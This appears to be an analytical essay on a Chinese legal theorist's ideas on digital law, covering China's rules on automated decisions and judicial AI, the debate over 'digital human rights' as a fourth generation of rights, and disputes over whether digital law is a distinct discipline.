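Chinese law now addresses several of Ma's concerns. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law (English text in China Daily, 2021) requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids unreasonable price differences. People greatly affected by such a decision can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Companies that use automated marketing must also offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse, as Xinhua (2021) reported when the law passed.

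These rights are weaker than they sound. In *自动化决策权利对抗体系的完善* ("Perfecting the System of Rights against Automated Decisions"), Niu Binbin and Chen Yongbo (2024) criticise Article 24 for vague concepts and a lack of procedural remedies. They propose limiting "major impact" to real harm to a person's legal position, which would make the provision clearer but let fewer people use it.

Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that ranks and selects what users see, took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration drafted them, and the final version added more agencies to enforce them, according to DigiChina (2022), a translation project at Stanford. Providers must give users a convenient way to switch recommendations off, which the Chinese commentary translated by CSIS presents as part of a global precedent. They must also explain algorithms that have a major impact on users'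 rights, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. For many breaches, regulators start with a warning or an order to fix the problem. Where no other law sets a penalty, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules, puts the fine for serious or continuing breaches at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large platform.

China's market and cyberspace authorities went further in 2026, issuing rules on how platforms draft and enforce their own policies, Xin Yuan reports in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*. Platforms may not use data, algorithms or those policies to charge different prices for the same goods under similar conditions. The rules fit Ma's account of private power better than his remedy, since the state now supervises the rule-making that he wanted to leave largely to the platforms.

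The Supreme People's Court issued Opinions on judicial AI in December 2022, separate from its 2026 Opinions on AI disputes. The 2022 Opinions allow AI to assist judges but not to decide in their place, however advanced it becomes. Judges remain responsible for the outcome, and users can decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Wei Gao and Lu Xu explain that parties to civil and administrative cases in any Chinese court can also choose whether to complete each part of the process online or offline. This protects people who would find a digital court harder to use than a physical one.

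These texts resemble Ma's proposals, but that is not evidence that he or his book influenced them. In 2018 he cited the European Union's right against automated decisions as an existing model, and in 2020 he observed that most countries already treated judicial algorithms as assistants. The rules also leave the Colorado problem he raised largely unsolved, because none of them requires an agency to check that its software applies the statute correctly. The right to an explanation helps a person who already suspects a mistake, and the 2022 rules on algorithms cover online services, not benefits offices.

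### A model for Asia?

A paper presented in Indonesia in 2026 recommends China's digital courts to the rest of Asia, but its authorship is uncertain. The conference site has one copy of the abstract under Ma's name, in *A Transferable Model of Judicial Reform*, and an identical copy under the name of You Bohao, an undergraduate at his university. The programme of the Asian Law Institute (2026) lists You and Huang Haozhen for the session on 4 June, but not Ma, so it is safer to treat the paper as work from Ma's circle than as a statement of his own views.

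The abstract describes a model in which the central authorities set principles, local courts experiment and universities work with both. Its examples are Shanghai's "Five Digital Aids" for judges and Hangzhou's internet court, which it describes as a global leader. Ma was far less enthusiastic about the Hangzhou court in 2018. The abstract says other Asian countries could adapt the model to their own legal traditions and technology instead of simply imitating the West. It gives no figures on whether the Chinese systems made judgments fairer or more accurate, and it doesn't mention the limits Ma set out in 2020.

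## What have Chinese legal theorists accepted and disputed?

Chinese jurists have argued at length with Ma's articles, but few seem to have responded in print to the book itself.

### The book and its prize

The best evidence of how the profession received the book is its first prize in the fifth China Law Outstanding Achievement Awards, given by the China Law Society. Wang Han reports the prize in the title of a 2023 magazine article and calls the book a blueprint for legal change in the digital age there. Sun Jianwei, an editor at the Shanghai law journal 东方法学, cites the article. Huaqiao University dates a third prize of its own in the awards to 8 May 2023, and Peking University Law School (2024) lists another first prize, for Guo Li's monograph on sovereign wealth funds. Because Ma held office in the society's association for legal theory, the prize is better evidence of his standing among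 colleagues than of how well his argument stood up to criticism.

In October 2023 the newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* (2023) listed the proposed winners of Shanghai's prizes for philosophy and social science. Ma's 2020 article on judicial AI was one of 70 papers proposed for a first prize. His monograph was not among the 38 books proposed for a first prize, though he may have entered the article instead.

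Scholars who survey the field also do not cite the book. Song and Zhao (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* ("The Foundation and Expansion of Digital Law Research in China"), cite five works by Ma, but not this one. Their list of the field's representative books instead includes his *数字法治概论* ("Introduction to the Digital Rule of Law", 2022). Sun cites Wang's article but not the book, in a passage urging scholars to build general theory from narrow topics. No critical review was found.

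### Ma's case for a fourth generation

His articles on human rights drew a much livelier response. The French jurist Karel Vasak originated the idea of generations of human rights, which he sorted by the period that produced them. Civil and political rights came from the revolutions against feudal rule, and economic, social and cultural rights from the socialist movements. Collective rights, such as the right to development, came from the struggle against colonialism.

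In 2019 the legal theorist Zhang Wenxian introduced the term digital human rights (数字人权) for rights concerning data, digital access and automated decisions, and placed them at the core of a fourth generation of human rights (第四代人权). Ma developed the thesis the same year in the journal 中国法学 (*China Legal Science*). Southeast University's digest quotes several earlier, more cautious writers, who held between 2008 and 2016 that "internet human rights" were familiar rights that people now exercised online.

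According to the digest, Ma starts from the claim that the information revolution is reshaping human rights. He thinks it has changed their content, raised the values behind them, and spread the corresponding duties across society, so that these duties no longer fall mainly on the state.

This rests on Ma's claim that people who once existed only physically have become "information persons" (信息人), who live in physical and virtual space at once. In his account, their data is fragmented, mobile and visible, and gradually forms an entity of its own. Ma's main critic, Liu Zhiqiang (2021), quotes this claim in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权* ("Digital Human Rights Are Not a Fourth Generation of Human Rights"). Ma derives rights from his claim, including control over one's data, its expression and fair use, privacy and property.

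The "two attributes" in Ma's 2021 lecture very probably reflect the same idea, since Liu reports that supporters of digital human rights see people as having a double aspect, "biological–informational". The same year, Gong Xianghe published an article on the "digital attribute" (数字属性) of human beings in the law journal of Ma's university. If this reading is right, Ma had by then made the human rights thesis part of his general case for new law, so objections to the thesis bear on that case too.

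Ma maintained the thesis after Liu's attack and, with a colleague, presented it to English-speaking readers in *Identifying the fourth generation of human rights in digital era* (Song and Ma, 2022). The paper has 13 citations in the Scinapse index.

### Liu Zhiqiang's three objections

Liu, who works at Guangzhou University's human rights institute, grants for the sake of argument that digital rights are human rights, then asks whether they form a new generation of human rights. He compares the generations by who holds the rights, who owes the duties and how the two sides relate.

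| Generation | Who holds the rights | Who owes the duties | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Individuals | The state and other individuals | Defence against interference |
| Second | Individuals | The state, with some duties for companies | Defence, plus cooperation to provide benefits |
| Third | Individuals, groups, peoples and states | The same, plus the international community | Defence and cooperation, plus a struggle for recognition |
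| Digital, as Liu reads it | Individuals | The state, platforms and other companies | Defence and cooperation |

On this comparison, digital human rights look just like second-generation rights, so Liu treats them as extra content for existing categories. For example, officials threaten the presumption of innocence when they use a data blacklist to treat someone as guilty before trial, and an employer who hires with a biased program threatens the right to work.

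Liu's test for a fourth generation of rights is too strict. It requires all three elements to change, but by his own account individuals held the rights in both the first and second generations, so the second would fail the test too. He also notes that other scholars count generations differently. Qiu Ben, for example, separates them by the problems and spirit of each era, which would suit Ma much better. Much of this part of the dispute is about how to use the word "generation".

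Liu next asks whether digital human rights are human rights. In his view, a legal human right must rest on a moral one, and a moral one on what makes people human. If Ma bases digital human rights on the information person, Liu argues, he defines humanity by features that engineers could reproduce. A person's data double might then claim rights against that person, and a machine with enough reasoning, imagination and judgement might qualify for human rights. If people can make or alter humanity, an important objection to editing human genes also loses its force. Liu would rather rely on Kant's idea of people as rational and morally responsible, together with Marx's view that they develop through social life.

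AI systems have much more of the reasoning and language ability Liu discusses than they had in 2021, so Liu's worry is less remote, although Chinese courts still refuse to treat AI as a person. But Ma could drop the concept of the information person without losing much. Someone with a false credit record is an ordinary human being who needs a home and a job, and those needs can justify a right to correct the record. Liu's objection damages Ma's most ambitious philosophical claim, but not the case for particular data rights.

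The remaining objection concerns China's constitution, which lists no digital rights. Liu accepts that jurists can derive unlisted basic rights by reading Article 33, under which the state respects and protects human rights, together with Article 38, on personal dignity. But such a right must be one that people cannot survive and develop without, and it must protect human dignity, whose core he takes to be autonomy. He thinks only control over one's own information meets the dignity condition. Most other digital rights already have a basis in the Civil Code, which lets people inspect, copy, correct and delete their data, and people can enforce these rights in court.

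Liu says control over one's information can be a basic right, but inconsistently lists it among the data rights that people can do without. He takes his idea of what is indispensable from a 2019 Communist Party decision on public services, which covers schooling, health care, work and social security. A list of public services was likely to omit protection against surveillance. He also denies that digital life has transformed the right to education, which he says depends on factors such as admission, fees and teachers. This is an odd claim, because the pandemic had moved Chinese schools online a year before he published it. Merten Reglitz, whose article appears in the Southeast digest, applies a similar minimum standard but reaches the opposite result, arguing that people need internet access to lead minimally decent lives.

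### The argument since 2021

Song and Zhao divide scholars into supporters, opponents and a middle group. The middle group, which includes Gong and Ding Xiaodong, sees digital human rights as new content that grows out of traditional human rights. Liu wrote about the subject again in 2022, in an article whose subtitle addresses Ma by name.

Lu Pingxin (2024), in *数字时代的“数字人权”之辩* ("The Debate on Digital Human Rights in the Digital Age"), rejects the division of human rights into generations, including the first three, which Lu thinks hides how the rights work together. In Lu's account, liberties drive industrial change but expose people to its harms, political rights let people help overcome those harms, and social rights commit the state to protecting the weak. Lu also draws on Marx's distinction between what people essentially are and the alienated conditions they live in, and argues that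 calling humans "digital beings" confuses the two. If Lu is right about the generations, Liu's first objection also loses its basis, because it relies on the same division.

*A Further Study of the Deconstruction and Inquiry of "Digital Human Rights"* takes up Liu's point about human nature and also objects, on method, that political decisions about the concept have become disconnected from scholarly proof. Others have continued to use the concept. *生成式人工智能的人权风险及其法律治理* (2024) ("The Human Rights Risks of Generative AI and Their Legal Governance") recommends a theory of digital human rights suited to China as a long-term way to stop digital power from expanding improperly.

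Ma has kept the concept of digital human rights, and his work has turned to policy. According to Nanchang University, he called for the protection of these rights in November 2023. Ma and Li Dan (2024) then described a Chinese approach to protecting them in *数字人权保护的“中国策略”* ("The 'China Strategy' for Digital Human Rights Protection") and offered it as a model for the world. Their abstract contains neither the phrase "fourth generation" nor a reply to Liu. It also presents the Chinese state almost entirely as a protector, whereas the thesis Liu criticised also gave the state duties of restraint, such as not leaking or misusing the data it collects.

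### One right as a test

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law illustrates the practical stakes. It gives people the right to refuse a purely automated decision that greatly affects them. Suppose a program correctly rejects a woman's application for housing benefit and the agency explains the decision, but she wants a person to decide.

If her right comes only from the statute, the legislature can narrow it, for instance by redefining what counts as a great effect. If it applies an older human right, such as a fair hearing or social assistance, she has to show that automation damaged what the older right protects, which is hard when the result is correct and she can appeal. The lorry driver fined at Tangshan would have a better case, because he had no chance to object before he was fined.

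But if refusing automated judgement is a human right in itself, she is wronged because no human made the decision. She then has a claim even though the program got the answer right, and the legislature needs a good reason to take that claim away. Chinese courts can't strike down statutes as unconstitutional, so the new right would work mainly by guiding legislators and the judges who interpret their laws. The right would still have some value, but calling it "fourth-generation" would add nothing further.

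Liu's own account of dignity gives some support to the right to refuse purely automated decisions. He writes that treating people as objects to be controlled or decided about violates their dignity, and such decisions arguably do that. He would still leave gaps in data protection to the civil law, and later legislation partly supports his view. Seven months after his article appeared, the legislature created the right to refuse by ordinary statute.

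European countries also managed without a new generation of rights. Gianclaudio Malgieri, in a 2019 comparison included in the Southeast digest, found nine countries that had adopted specific rules on automated decisions under the EU's data protection regulation. Some rules covered only decisions with legal or similarly harmful effects, while others covered any decision with a significant impact. France and Hungary gave people a right to an explanation, and Slovenia required an assessment of the effects on human rights.

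Ma's theory is more useful when a company makes the decision. The duty to give a fair hearing traditionally falls on the state, so it does little for a trader whose online shop is closed by a platform's software. Liu writes in a footnote that private law contains no relationship between rights and power, which Ma's account of private power contradicts. Readers who accept that account have a reason to extend human rights obligations to platforms, while those who don't will treat the trader's dispute as a matter for contract and consumer law. In China the difference is smaller than it sounds, because Article 24 already binds companies.

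### Has digital law arrived?

The dispute over digital law (数字法学), the study of law in a digital society, is also partly about a label, but in this case degrees, research posts and journal space depend on the label. Ma set out his position in a 2022 article, *数字法学的理论表达* ("The Theoretical Expression of Digital Law"). According to Song and Zhao, he thinks modern legal scholarship as a whole is turning into digital law, rather than gaining a supplement or a new branch. Digital law, in his view, has its own theory, values and disciplinary structure.

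Song Weizhi (2024) rejects this in *数字法学真的来了吗?* ("Has Digital Law Really Arrived?"). He argues that the field has no clear set of problems of its own, because its problems are essentially technical and jurists can deal with them by improving existing theory. He also finds no new theory in it and says it has not moved beyond the traditional framework for thinking about power. If he is right, Ma's private power is an old concept applied to a new holder. He calls digital law a vague summary of the settings in which people use technology. He adds that "digital society" is only one of many ways to look at society, so its arrival doesn't oblige legal scholars to change course, an argument that challenges the premise in the title of Ma's book.

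Zhang Zhijian's 2024 reply, "Digital Law Really Has Arrived" (数字法学真的来了), appeared in the law journal of Ma's university. Ma was the journal's editor-in-chief in late 2023. Sun gives a fuller answer. He thinks a discipline needs a field of problems, a body of knowledge and organisations to pass it on, and that digital law has all of these. He says even its opponents mostly admit that there are problems centred on algorithms, data and platforms, and merely rename them "technical settings". He also thinks it's circular to demand a mature theory before recognising a discipline, since new disciplines mature only after people start working in them.

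This answers the complaint about problems better than the one about theory. Institutes and degree courses show that many people study the field, but Song Weizhi wanted to know what they had discovered that older legal theory couldn't explain. *论数字法学研究范式的转向* ("On the Shift of Research Paradigm in Digital Law", 2024) defends the field more modestly, arguing that digital law has always centred on legal relationships and uses technical knowledge only as supporting evidence. That rebuts the charge that the field has abandoned legal scholarship, but it also makes the field look less new.

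In *复杂系统与智能涌现* ("Complex Systems and Intelligence Emergence", 2024), Mei Xiaying argues that digital law lags behind technology because its scholars still think in traditional ways, breaking systems into parts and looking for simple chains of cause and effect. He proposes borrowing from complex systems theory, the study of how order emerges when many parts interact.

Officially, digital law's status as a discipline is largely settled. The central offices of the Communist Party and the government have called for faster development of digital law as an emerging discipline, and universities have set up master's and doctoral programmes in it. Song and Zhao point out that the policy does not define how the field relates to law as a whole.

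The academic growth is just as clear. Sun counted articles in the journals of China's main social science citation index. Digital law accounted for 787 of 8,875 law articles (8.9%) in 2016 and 1,935 of 8,285 (23.4%) in 2024. His count is generous because he searched for 13 terms as broad as "network", "robot" and "personal information". It could include an article on online fraud by a criminal lawyer unfamiliar with digital law as a discipline.

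Sun also says the numbers grew because a fashionable topic brings citations to journals and publications to authors. He says many articles identify the risks of some new technology by piecing together older discussions, then propose remedies too vague to use. Few authors have technical training, and some seem to have learned about the technology from science fiction. The field's influential ideas, such as "code is law", still come largely from the West. Song and Zhao add that scholars bring technical terms into law without defining them, and they take seriously Liu Yanhong's charge that the field produces academic bubbles.

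Song, Zhao and Sun are sympathetic to Ma, but none of them accepts that the transformation he describes has happened. Song and Zhao divide the field's development into three stages: scholars first apply technology to legal work, then study the legal problems it causes, and finally replace the foundations of modern law. They regard the last stage as a worthy aim, but think mainstream research is still in the first two and may stay there for a long time. Sun is more sceptical and thinks it is an exaggeration to call technology's effect on legal theory "subversive". He argues that principles such as freedom of contract and no punishment without law have survived, and that judges can solve many digital problems by reading words like "space" and "property" more broadly.
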